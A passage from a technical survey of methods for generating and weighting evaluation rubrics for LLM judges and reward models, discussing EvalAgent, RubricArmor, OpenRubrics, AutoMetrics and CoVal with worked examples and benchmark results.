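| Check the result, not the method | Opens with a childhood story | Makes clear that the speaker is her sibling |
| Don't add requirements | Quotes a poem | Leave it out |

The prompt also includes an instruction not to "exclude alternative correct answers". A model can easily turn the features of one good toast into requirements, and a judge will then penalize equally good toasts that take another approach. The prompt sets no target for the number of criteria, which helps avoid padding.

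Yes/no questions help different judges reach the same verdict. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) broke criteria down into such questions and tested 12 judges. The average agreement between judges rose by 0.45, and the scores correlated strongly with human judgments.

Other prompts ask only for criteria that separate good responses from bad ones. The prompt in *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write research reports, tells the generator to distinguish between the responses it sees and to leave out generic criteria that apply equally to all of them. This suits the prompt's purpose of finding differences that an existing rubric misses. But a rubric made only of such criteria could omit a basic requirement that all the sample responses happened to meet and that a later response might not.

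*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) provides a toolkit for assembling systems that generate checklists and score responses with them. Developers can use it to try several of these approaches without building each one from scratch.

The choice of generator can matter more than the wording of the prompt. Yang and colleagues gave five models the same prompt and had the same judge apply the rubrics they wrote. One test was JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions that each come with two responses, one of them objectively correct. The judge's accuracy ranged from 62% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 85% with rubrics from GLM-5.1. A likely reason is that a stronger generator can put the correct answer in the rubric.

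Using a stronger model to write the criteria didn't help on Chat-Hard, a set of chat responses that depart subtly from the instructions. All five generators scored between 73% and 76%, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest. Success on problems with a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can write good criteria for tasks without one, such as writing a toast.

### Finding requirements that the user does not state

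A model can find explicit criteria by splitting an instruction into its parts. Implicit criteria are harder to find because users leave them out, either thinking them too obvious to mention or not knowing the conventions of the task. In *EVALAGENT*, Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025) looked for these criteria in advice on the web. They didn't count self-evident requirements, such as staying on topic, as implicit.

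Their example is a request for an academic talk about coffee intake and research productivity. Searching for those words would mostly find pages about coffee, so the system searches for advice on giving talks:

1. A model writes three search queries about the kind of task, such as "what are the key components of an academic talk".
2. For each query, the system retrieves 30 web pages. The model rates each page for expertise and relevance, and the system keeps the best five.
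3. The model answers the query from each page, then merges the answers into one list of advice. A page with no useful advice adds nothing.
4. The model combines the lists for the three queries and rewrites the advice as yes/no criteria for the user's request. It removes criteria that no one could check from a single response, such as whether the writer revised the draft.
5. The model rates each remaining criterion from 0 to 10 for relevance, and the system ranks them.

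For the coffee talk, one criterion is that the response should focus on big-picture questions. In another example, a search for advice on fight scenes produced the criteria that the pace should vary and the conflict should have consequences.

EvalAgent can require 180 model calls for one rubric before it extracts any advice, since it may rate 30 pages twice for each of three queries. It uses a small model, GPT-4o-mini, for every step, and a developer could save the results for later tasks of the same kind.

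#### Novelty and usefulness

Three people reviewed 700 criteria for 54 instructions. They judged whether each criterion was obvious from the instruction and rated its usefulness from 1 to 3.

| Source of the criteria | Average number | Judged obvious | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the instruction into its parts | 6 | 96% | 2.94 |
| Asking a model for 30 criteria | 30 | 78% | 2.67 |
| Web advice (EvalAgent) | 22 | 58% | 2.46 |
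| People | 9 | 73% | 2.69 |

Among the three automatic methods, the less obvious the criteria were, the less useful the raters found them on average. Criteria from people were an exception, because the raters found them less obvious than the 30 that a model wrote but slightly more useful. Some of the trade-off follows from how the usefulness ratings are defined. A 2 means that a feature would be nice to have, and a 3 means that a response would be noticeably worse without it, which is nearly always true of something the user asked for.

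The average rating also doesn't show how many useful criteria each method finds. On this scale, the average is 2 plus the share of 3s minus the share of 1s, so an average of 2.46 means that at least 46% of the ratings were 3s. For a list of 22 criteria, that is equivalent to about ten essential ones. Splitting the instruction can produce at most six. The web-derived list thus contains more essential criteria, but also many more optional ones.

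If the two lists were combined with equal weights, the 22 web-derived criteria would account for 79% of the score, and a response could compensate for ignoring the instruction by following general writing advice. As with general qualities, it would be safer to give the web-derived criteria a small weight, or to use them only to choose among responses that meet the explicit criteria.

Web-derived criteria are well suited to that second role because responses often fail them. GPT-4o's first drafts met 79% of the criteria made by splitting up the instruction but only 57% of the web-derived ones. When GPT-4o revised its drafts, it fixed 77% of the failures on web-derived criteria, so most of the failed criteria described something a writer could act on. Some were unsuitable, such as one that required charts from a model that could only produce text.

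The usefulness ratings are also uncertain because Wadhwa and colleagues selected the raters for their English and reliability, not for expertise in the tasks. Someone who has never given an academic talk may think a convention of such talks is optional when an experienced speaker would not.

Adding the web-derived criteria to 30 that the model wrote without searching gave the best results. The combined list of about 55 covered 74% of the criteria that people wrote or checked, compared with 69% for a list of 60 that the model wrote on its own. Wadhwa and colleagues did not test whether either list helps a judge pick the response that people prefer.

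### Splitting criteria that most responses pass

A criterion that every response passes can't help a judge choose between them. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen and colleagues use sample responses to find such criteria and make them narrower. They call the method recursive rubric decomposition:

1. A model reads the task and eight sample responses, then proposes criteria.
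2. It checks which samples meet each criterion. If more than two do, it splits the criterion into narrower ones.
3. One filter removes any criterion that favours a weak model's response over a stronger model's. Another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. The process continues until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

If most of the sample toasts mention the bride's father, for instance, the model might split a criterion about him into two: whether the toast recalls something he said and whether it then returns to a happier subject. In tests of this method, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

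More criteria only help if they measure different things. Suppose that each of m criteria points to the better response with strength μ, that its errors have standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two criteria have correlation ρ. With equal weights, the probability that the whole rubric picks the wrong response is at most

e^(−mμ² ÷ (2σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)))

For example, if μ²/σ² = 0.2 and the errors are independent, going from 7 criteria to 20 lowers this limit from 0.50 to 0.14. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 instead, the limit falls only from 0.78 to 0.74. Shen and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of criteria that tend to give the same answers. They estimate the correlations from unlabelled responses, so this step needs no human ratings either. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with a third, each gets about three-quarters of the third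 one's weight.

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o as both generator and judge. PPE is a collection of about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot responses.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the task and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| After splitting and filtering, with equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
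| With weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics written from the task alone made judgments much worse on both JudgeBench and PPE. Ties caused by broad criteria may explain part of the decline. On JudgeBench, most of the recovery came from showing sample responses to the model writing the rubric. On PPE, which is closer to ordinary use, using a rubric was better than using none only after its criteria were split and filtered.

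Accuracy on JudgeBench depended on which model generated the samples, at 72.4% with samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Both responses in every test pair came from GPT-4o, so Gemini's samples may have helped by supplying correct answers that GPT-4o couldn't produce. A team without access to a stronger model would probably see a smaller improvement.

The filter that compares a weak model with a strong one can also remove good criteria. Shen and colleagues warn that people sometimes prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and a stronger model doesn't always do better on these. They recommend turning the filter off for such tasks. Splitting criteria too finely can also make them describe quirks of the eight samples.

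Yang and colleagues' comparison suggests that these risks are real. The version with equal weights did better than a plain request for criteria on all four parts of JudgeBench, but worse on safety questions (80.9% against 89.9%) and ordinary chat (60.0% against 64.4%).

### Reusing old rubrics one criterion at a time

A model writing criteria can use sample responses to see how answers differ, and older human-written rubrics to see what people considered important. RubricRAG reuses whole rubrics. RubricDuo, by Deng and colleagues, also reuses individual criteria from other fields.

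A model first labels every old criterion with the requirements behind it. It then merges equivalent labels, so that a spending limit for a dinner and one for a travel itinerary both fall under "budget compliance". Each label stays linked to the original criteria and prompts, because the generator needs that context to determine which details it can reuse.

On RubricBench, using these old criteria to revise a draft rubric raised accuracy from about 50% to 53%. The network of labels contributed little to this. When Deng and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary search by meaning and keywords, but still revised the criteria one by one, accuracy was 53.0% instead of 53.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A team with a collection of old rubrics can probably skip the labelling and use ordinary search when revising each draft criterion.

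Existing rubrics can help even when they come from another field. Using only RubricBench's general rubrics, RubricDuo raised accuracy on HealthBench's medical conversations from 41.4% to 47.9%, and with 1,000 medical rubrics it reached 52.0%. The method needs no ratings of responses, but someone has to write the original rubrics. Deng and colleagues used 917 for RubricBench.

### Attacking a rubric to find its gaps

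None of these methods checks whether a bad response could pass the finished rubric. A toast could satisfy the criterion "mentions her late father" with a tasteless joke about his death. Such gaps matter most when a developer uses the rubric to train a model, because training rewards any response that scores well.

RubricArmor, the system in *Rubric Armor*, looks for these gaps by writing bad responses on purpose. It starts with a rubric from the prompt described earlier, then repeats the following steps:

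1. An attacker model writes a response that should pass every criterion but still fail the task, and describes the fault.
2. The judge checks that the response really does pass every criterion.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, checks that the fault is present and serious.
4. A repair model changes the rubric as little as possible to catch this fault and similar ones.
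5. The judge confirms that the bad response now fails, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In one example, the first rubric checked only that a response named Paris as the capital of France. A response that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks until the system added a criterion for location.

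RubricArmor averaged 77.1% on the nine sets of response pairs, compared with 70.1% for the initial rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. It improved on the initial rubrics in every set, including chat and safety. On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria. Recursive decomposition, by contrast, needed about 20. However, the comparison doesn't include a judge without a rubric, so we can't tell from it whether RubricArmor's criteria are better than none.

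The method depends on the attacker writing deliberately bad responses. When the attacker only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%, barely higher than with the initial rubrics. Describing faults amounts to asking a model to criticize its own rubric, and some of the resulting changes probably penalized good responses. When the attacker wrote responses without trying to make them bad, accuracy was 72.8%.

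Strong generators still benefited, but less on questions with a correct answer. With GLM-5.1, the method added only about one point on JudgeBench, where the initial rubrics already reached 85%. It added more than five points on Chat-Hard, where a stronger generator alone hadn't helped. Attacks therefore look promising for tasks where a good response depends on following subtle instructions.

The main drawback is that each prompt can take several rounds of model calls, although the process stopped early for more than half of the prompts. The quality judge is also a language model. If it rates an unusual but good response as bad, the repair will make the rubric worse.

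*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a related method that uses synthetic pairs of responses to compare two versions of a rubric and discourages unnecessary criteria. It has the same two weaknesses. Each round adds computation, and the model that compares responses may misjudge work it can't verify, such as complex code. *Rubrics on Trial* suggests using the improved rubrics to train a generator, so that later prompts need only one model call.

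### Training a generator on its own rubrics

In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a rubric generator without collecting human ratings. They reason that each rubric for a prompt will miss something, but a response written to satisfy a thorough rubric should also do well on the others.

For each training prompt, the generator writes eight rubrics. A second model writes one response to satisfy each rubric, then scores every response with every rubric. The main reward for a rubric is the average score of the response written for it:

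reward for rubric i = (1/m) × Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ ÷ Pⱼ)

Here m is the number of valid rubrics, sᵢⱼ is the score that rubric j gives to the response written for rubric i, and Pⱼ is the highest score that rubric j allows. Suppose there are three rubrics for the wedding toast. Rubric A covers only jokes, B covers jokes, the father and the length, and C covers the father and the length. The scores, already divided by the maximum, might be:

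| Toast written for | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Rubric B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Rubric C | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Rubric B receives the highest reward, so the generator learns to write more rubrics like it. The generator also receives smaller rewards for criteria that distinguish between responses, and a penalty for any criterion that always gives the same answers as another.

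Chen and colleagues tested the generator on 700 prompts about health, finance, law and research, each with an expert-written rubric. A judge ranked eight responses to each prompt, once with the generated rubric and once with the expert one. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.45, up from 0.32 before this stage of training. Rubrics from the much larger GPT-5.2 scored 0.43. Training with the main reward alone gave almost all of the improvement, reaching 0.44.

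Strong responses remained difficult to tell apart, which a developer needs to do when choosing between strong models. When Chen and colleagues kept only the three responses that the expert rubric ranked highest, the correlation fell to 0.21, although this was still better than GPT-5.2's 0.17.

The generator also had to be trained on about 207,000 rubrics written by other models before it could learn from its own. Its rubrics average about 1,250 tokens, compared with 650 for GPT-5.2, so each judgment takes more compute. Some of its advantage may come from covering more points.

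The reward also doesn't correct errors that all eight rubrics share. If they all miss a requirement, the generator earns no extra reward for later adding it to a single rubric, because the other rubrics give no credit for it. If they all contain the same mistaken requirement, training reinforces the mistake. RubricArmor can avoid the first problem when its attacker finds a response that exposes the missing requirement, but it also depends on which faults its models recognize.

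Training can also change what the judge has to check. *EvoLM* (2026) reports that the share of criteria consisting only of a label fell from 21.9% to 0.3% as a generator trained, while the share containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For one mathematics problem, a criterion came to include the correct maximum area, 144, and in mathematics a single criterion of this kind carried 80% of the weight. This lets a small judge check an answer it couldn't work out, but if the generator gets the answer wrong, the judge will reward responses that make the same error.

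## Deriving criteria from human ratings and preferences

Many developers already have records of what people liked, such as ratings, thumbs up or down, or choices between two responses. They can give a language model these records, rather than the task alone, and ask it to state the criteria behind them.

Suppose people preferred wedding toast B to wedding toast A. A model comparing the two could explain the choice by noting that B mentions the bride's late father, keeps to two minutes, or has fewer jokes. Each explanation fits, but a single choice isn't enough to tell which one is right. Any method that derives criteria from preferences needs a way to rule out the wrong explanations.

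### Comparing a preferred response with a rejected one

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, tested each rubric against the choice it was meant to explain:

1. A model reads a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response won.
2. It writes hard rules, which are requirements stated in the prompt, and principles, which are broader qualities that make the winner better.
3. The same model rereads the responses with the rubric and picks one. If it picks the loser, the system discards the whole rubric.

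They used the surviving rubrics to train a rubric generator and a judge. In one test, the prompt asked for a vivid and unique character in fewer than two paragraphs. The generator wrote two hard rules, on strong imagery and the paragraph limit, and five principles, including memorable traits, sensory details and originality. One response had richer language but broke the limit. Two judges without rubrics chose it, while the new judge checked the limit first and chose the other. But the rubric rewards imagery at least twice, in a hard rule and in the principle about sensory details. *CDRRM* (2026) criticizes earlier generated rubrics for this kind of overlap.

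The filter in step 3 is weak. A rubric with no useful content would pass about half the time, because the model has only two responses to choose from. A useless criterion can also survive because the others in its rubric are good. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that tests each criterion separately. It also has a model write a new response that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one, in order to test each criterion on a comparison other than the one that produced it.

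Across ten tests, the trained 8-billion-parameter generator and judge picked the better response 68.5% of the time. The same base model scored 58.9% when it wrote and applied rubrics without this training, and the best rival of similar size scored 61.7%. In the published version by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), the advantage over rivals of similar size is 8.4% instead of 6.8%.

Rubrics didn't help on every kind of prompt. When Liu and colleagues used commercial models without further training, adding a rubric raised accuracy from 13% to 43% on prompts with precise instructions but lowered it from 90% to 80% on ordinary chat.

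Many of the preference labels in the training data, specifically those for science and medical prompts, came from reward models, which are trained to predict what people prefer. The criteria therefore partly describe the reward models' predictions rather than people's own preferences.

### Condensing criteria from many pairs

A rubric that explains one choice may be useless for another prompt. *SibylSense* (2026) addresses this by instructing a model to replace the details of a task with general descriptions. For example, an observation about unstated assumptions in one response becomes a criterion against unsupported claims in any response.

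Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, combined criteria from many pairs into one small set:

1. A model writes criteria that explain one human choice, and a judge applies them. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times.
2. After every ten pairs, a program selects the criteria that differ most in meaning and drops near-repeats.
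3. The process stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing new.
4. A model groups the remaining criteria into five dimensions, each with several concrete checks.

The preferences came from HelpSteer3, a collection of human choices between chatbot responses. The first draft criteria reproduced 86% of the choices, and revising them raised this to 96%. The process stopped after only 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria.

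To select criteria in step 2, the program converts each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how much variety the set contains:

variety = ½ log det(I + EᵀE ÷ (ε²n))

Here n is the number of criteria, E is the table of their number lists, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. If every list has length 1, a single criterion gives a value of 0.80. Adding a completely unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. Adding a copy to a set of two unrelated criteria lowers the value, and the program uses this drop to decide when to stop.

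This measure is based only on what the criteria mean, so a criterion that explained thirty choices counts no more than one that explained a single choice, and an odd criterion can displace a reliable one. The selection still helped: accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges, was 75.6% without criteria, 79.1% with criteria picked at random from the pool, and 82.3% with the selected ones. Random criteria were therefore enough for about half of the improvement.

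Xie and colleagues then tested each of the five dimensions alone, and measured how much accuracy fell when they removed it from the set.

| Dimension | How often it favours one response | Correct when it does | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 92% | 63% | 4.4 points |
| Compliance with requirements | 86% | 59% | 3.7 points |
| Clarity and structure | 98% | 65% | 7.1 points |
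| Complete and coherent coverage | 97% | 66% | 4.8 points |
| Faithfulness to the story and context | 72% | 68% | 3.7 points |

No dimension is accurate alone, but each adds something to the others.

The condensed set loses detail. "Follow explicit constraints exactly" applies to any prompt, but the judge has to work out what the constraints are. A capable judge can often do this. In a programming task, the criterion led it to notice that a function returned the wrong type of data. But none of the five dimensions would prompt a judge to consider that a shy bride might not want to dance in front of her guests.

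In return, one rubric works for many prompts. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 82.5% to 86.3%. It is fairer to compare the rubric with hand-written general instructions, since these are also reusable and need no preference data. Across six judges, the learned rubric beat the hand-written instructions from one popular benchmark by 0.8 to 3.3 points.

Xie and colleagues also derived a rubric from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored the responses. It did almost as well as the rubric derived from human choices (85.1% against 86.3%), and most of its dimensions were similar. This suggests that such general criteria mostly describe a widely shared idea of a good response. A company would learn little from them about what its own users value.

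### Learning weights from human scores

Another approach is to have a model propose many criteria and use human ratings to set how much each one counts. *HD-Eval* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, had GPT-4 split a task into criteria and sub-criteria and score each response on all of them. It then fitted a small statistical model to predict expert ratings from these scores, and used that model to identify the most important criteria. GPT-4 split only those further.

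On the SummEval news summaries, the average Pearson correlation with experts, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, rose from 0.54 to 0.62. The weights mattered even more for judging how natural sentences about hotels sounded, where GPT-4's correlation was 0.44 without the criteria, 0.41 with a plain average of the criteria, and 0.51 with learned weights.

#### Generate, retrieve and regress

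Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, designed a system for developers who have only a few dozen ratings and no explanation of them:

1. **Generate.** A model writes ten single criteria and five rubrics for the task. The system adds two judge prompts that it tunes on rated examples.
2. **Retrieve.** The system combines these with 48 existing measures of text quality, then searches for the 30 candidates that best fit a description of the task.
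3. **Regress.** Every candidate scores the rated responses. A regression weights the candidates by how well they track the human ratings, keeps the top five and calculates their weights again.

The system then drops any model-written criterion with a negative weight, because a higher score on it should mean a better response. Finally, it writes a report of the weights and correlations for the developer to check.

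The regression is a simple form of partial least squares. It puts all the candidates' scores on the same scale, then finds the weights w that maximize

cov(Xw, y)², with the squared weights adding up to 1

where X contains the candidates' scores and y the human ratings. The solution makes each candidate's weight proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. If humour in toasts has a correlation of 0.6 with guests' ratings and clarity has one of 0.3, humour gets twice the weight.

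Ordinary regression would also adjust each weight for the overlap between candidates. With 30 candidates and a few dozen ratings, those adjustments would mostly fit noise. However, the simpler method gives full weight to both of two criteria that measure the same quality, so that quality counts twice.

The table shows Kendall correlations with human feedback on examples that the regression had not seen. Qwen3-32B was the judge in both columns.

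| Task | Human feedback | Judge alone | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | Ratings from 1 to 100 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot answers | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | Thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completions | Accepted or rejected | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

The product descriptions come from work on EvalGen, a tool that lets people revise criteria as they grade. The improvement was large for product descriptions but within the margin of error for chatbot answers. The results for travel plans were unstable because the system had only 37 rated plans to learn from. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the correlation was −0.03, worse than the judge's 0.20 alone.

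When there are few ratings, some criteria will match them by luck. If 30 independent criteria had nothing to do with quality, the best of them would still typically have a correlation of about 0.34 with 37 ratings, or 0.23 with 80. Ryan and colleagues tried between 5 and 640 ratings on three of the tasks and found that performance levelled off at about 80. Below that number, their system by default ignores the existing measures and uses only criteria generated for the task, which are less likely to match by chance.

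Pairwise choices can also be used to weight criteria. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) fits a sparse regression to human choices between generated images, giving most candidate criteria a weight of zero. It then looks for pairs that the remaining criteria get wrong and has a model write new criteria for them.

#### Weighting by the reliability of the verdict

A criterion may matter to people and still deserve a low weight because the judge can't assess it. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks the judge about each criterion in six different wordings. A unanimous verdict gets full weight, while the weight of a split verdict depends on about 2,000 earlier verdicts with known right answers. For example, if one wording in six disagrees, the weight is roughly the share of earlier cases in which at least one wording in six gave the wrong answer.

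With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, this raised accuracy on RubricBench from 78.0% to 80.2% for human-written rubrics and from 50.1% to 51.5% for model-written ones. Weighting cannot add a requirement that the rubric leaves out, and the gap between the two kinds of rubric grew slightly, from 27.9 points to 28.7.

### Asking people for their reasons

Developers can also ask people why they prefer a response. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each person up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy.

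For each prompt, participants ranked four responses. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (a response should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this) and could add their own, which nobody else rated. Language models removed entries that were unclear, irrelevant or impossible to apply, such as "I like this", which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

The full version of the dataset keeps all of these criteria, about 15 per prompt. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, its weight is 6 × 2 = 12. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 has a weight of 10, so a single participant can have a lot of influence.

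The core version has at most four equally weighted criteria per prompt. Language models reword every criterion as something a response should do, merge overlapping ones, and select the highest-rated criteria that are compatible. People then review the result.

#### What happens when participants disagree

The full version keeps criteria from both sides of a disagreement. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion requires the model to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another requires it to include the Islamic context, so no response can fully satisfy both. The core version drops both and keeps criteria on neutral tone, cited evidence, gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

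Selection doesn't always remove the conflict. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The core criteria require the response to avoid personal opinions but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which it can hardly do without taking a position.

Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the participants rate a criterion 10 and the other half rate it −10, its weight is zero, the same as for a criterion nobody cares about. For such prompts, Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting separate results for different groups or weightings instead of one definitive ranking.

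#### Testing the criteria on new responses

In a follow-up study, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked new sets of responses to 140 of the prompts. Each set contained the response that people had liked best, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be generally clearer and more helpful.

Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring response in slightly more than 60% of comparisons, whether they were new or had taken part before. Agreement was higher, at about 75% of pairs, when the scores were compared with the average ranking of all raters, because averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals. The core version, which has only four criteria, did as well as the full one.

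Small differences in score meant little, with the higher-scoring response winning only slightly more often than chance. Larger differences were more reliable.

### Criteria that stand in for length or style

People often prefer responses that are longer or better formatted, so a criterion can predict their choices without measuring what its wording describes. Suppose a "thoroughness" criterion has a correlation of 0.4 with human ratings. It also has a correlation of 0.8 with length, and length has one of 0.5 with the ratings. The partial correlation shows what remains after accounting for length:

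(r_cq − r_cl × r_lq) ÷ √((1 − r_cl²)(1 − r_lq²))

Here c is the criterion, q the human rating and l the length. The numerator is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the criterion doesn't help predict the ratings once length is known. AutoMetrics would still give it a substantial weight, because the weight depends only on the criterion's correlation with the ratings. A developer would need to check for this separately, for example by comparing responses of similar length.

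Some learned criteria explicitly reward style. The clarity dimension in Xie and colleagues' rubric has the judge look for headings, numbered steps or bullets, and removing this dimension lowered accuracy more than removing any other. People may find structured answers more useful, or formatting may only make answers look more careful, and measuring agreement with people's past choices can't distinguish between these explanations.

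RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks in that study, tests for style bias more directly. Its hard comparisons pair a good answer in a plain style with a worse one that is longer or more heavily formatted. On hard chat questions, Qwen3-32B chose the good answer only 37% of the time without criteria and 51% of the time with the learned rubric. The criteria reduced the bias, but the judge still did no better than random guessing.

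OpenRubrics and Xie et al. both tested for style bias indirectly. They used their judges to label pairs of responses, then trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer the winners. If a judge rewards style, the trained model should learn to write longer or more heavily formatted answers, and its results should fall once a benchmark adjusts for style. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that beat those of a fixed comparison model.

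| Source of the preferences | Arena-Hard | Adjusted for style | AlpacaEval | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a conventional reward model | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| *OpenRubrics* judge | 56.1 | 56.9 | 38.8 | 50.5 |
| Judge with Xie and colleagues' rubric | 54.2 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 42.2 |

After adjustment, the model trained with Skywork scored lower on both benchmarks, while the models trained with rubrics scored higher or about the same. Criteria therefore seem to reward style less than a conventional reward model does. However, both benchmarks use a model judge to pick the winners, so they can't show that people would agree.

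Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics by editing the responses it scored. When a model made responses worse, the score fell in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the task. The score moved less than in a random baseline when the edits were meant to preserve quality, such as rephrasing, reordering or changing the style. This useful check needs no new human ratings, but it relies on a model to make edits that actually preserve quality.

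In the CoVal follow-up, the general rewrite went through as many rounds of editing as the one based on the criteria, so extra polishing alone can't explain a preference for the latter. But this control is only partial, because adding the points that the criteria require may also make a response longer.

### Reusing fitted criteria on new tasks

A rubric that predicts ratings on one set of responses may fail on another, and the studies vary in how different their test data were from the data used to derive the rubrics.

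| Method | Source of the criteria or weights | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| *HD-Eval* | Up to half of a dataset's expert ratings | The other half of the same dataset |
| *AutoMetrics* | Ratings for one task | Other examples of that task |
| *CoVal* | Criteria and ratings for each prompt | New responses to the same prompts, with some new raters |
| *OpenRubrics* | Pairs from many collections | Mostly separate benchmarks |
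| Xie and colleagues | 70 pairs from general chat | Separate benchmarks, including mathematics, code and safety |

Xie and colleagues' test is the hardest of these, and their rubric helped less as the tasks became less like the original data. On RM-Bench, it added 6.6 points for chat, 2.6 for mathematics and 2.1 for code, but made no difference for safety questions that a model should answer. Xie and colleagues suggest deriving separate criteria for specialized fields.

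Both the number of ratings and the variety of prompts matter. Ryan and colleagues collected 200 attempts at airline customer-service tasks, covering only 25 different tasks. Two of the five criteria the regression selected had negative weights, and the system removed them. They warn that criteria fitted to so few tasks can reflect quirks of the data, and that someone who knows the field should review them. A developer can detect this problem by leaving all responses to some prompts out of the fitting and testing the criteria on those responses.

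Ryan and colleagues found that criteria produced with one model worked less well when another model applied them, so a team that changes its judge should refit the criteria. The responses being judged may also change as the model writing them is trained, so *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) proposes adding new criteria during training.

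## Comparing generated criteria with criteria written by people

A generated rubric can fit past ratings and still leave out something an expert would check. If people have written a rubric for the same task, a developer can look for such gaps by matching the two sets of criteria one by one, or by scoring the same responses with both rubrics and comparing the verdicts.

### Matching criteria and comparing verdicts

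Matching the criteria in a generated rubric to those in a reference rubric written by people produces two figures. Rubric recall is the share of reference criteria that the generated rubric also contains. The unmatched rate is the share of generated criteria with no counterpart in the reference rubric.

rubric recall = H ÷ M

unmatched rate = U ÷ K

M is the number of reference criteria, and H is how many of them match at least one generated criterion. K is the number of generated criteria, and U is how many of them match no reference criterion. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls U/K the "hallucination rate", which is accurate only if every generated criterion missing from the human rubric is wrong.

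The reference criteria are the four prompt-specific checks for the wedding toast: the speaker is the bride's sibling, the toast mentions her late father, it lasts about two minutes, and it doesn't put a shy bride on the spot. Suppose a model writes five criteria of its own. Toasts A and B are the same as before. Toast D is short and mentions the father, but asks the bride to stand up and say a few words.

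| Generated criterion | In the human rubric? | Toast A | Toast B | Toast D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions her late father | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lasts about two minutes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is heartfelt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opens with a childhood story | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ends with guests raising their glasses | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score with the generated rubric** | | **3/5** | **4/5** | **5/5** |
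| **Score with the human rubric** | | **1/4** | **4/4** | **3/4** |

The generated rubric contains two of the four reference criteria, so its recall is 50%. Three of its five criteria match nothing, so its unmatched rate is 60%. The two rubrics agree on two of the three pairs, since both rank B and D above A. But the generated rubric ranks D above B because it has no criterion about putting the bride on the spot, and the childhood story breaks what would otherwise be a tie.

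Matching the criteria shows which requirement is missing, and comparing verdicts shows whether the omission matters for a particular set of responses. If toasts A and B had been the only responses, the rubrics would have agreed completely.

Besides rank correlation and agreement on pairs, Chen and colleagues check whether the response that comes first under the generated rubric also comes first, or ties for first, under the expert one; in this example, it does not. Researchers can also compare the generated rubric's verdicts with people's own preferences, which avoids assuming that the human rubric is right. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a method for generating and refining rubrics, uses both human rubrics and people's preferences as references.

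Matching generated criteria to human-written ones is hard to automate. Counting shared words is a poor substitute for comparing meaning. When Dhole and Agichtein trained a generator on physicians' rubrics, it did best on word overlap but worse when a model compared the meaning of the criteria. A model that does the matching needs a rule for what counts as the same criterion. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, changing the matching prompt lowered a combined score for recall and precision from about 0.5 to 0.1.

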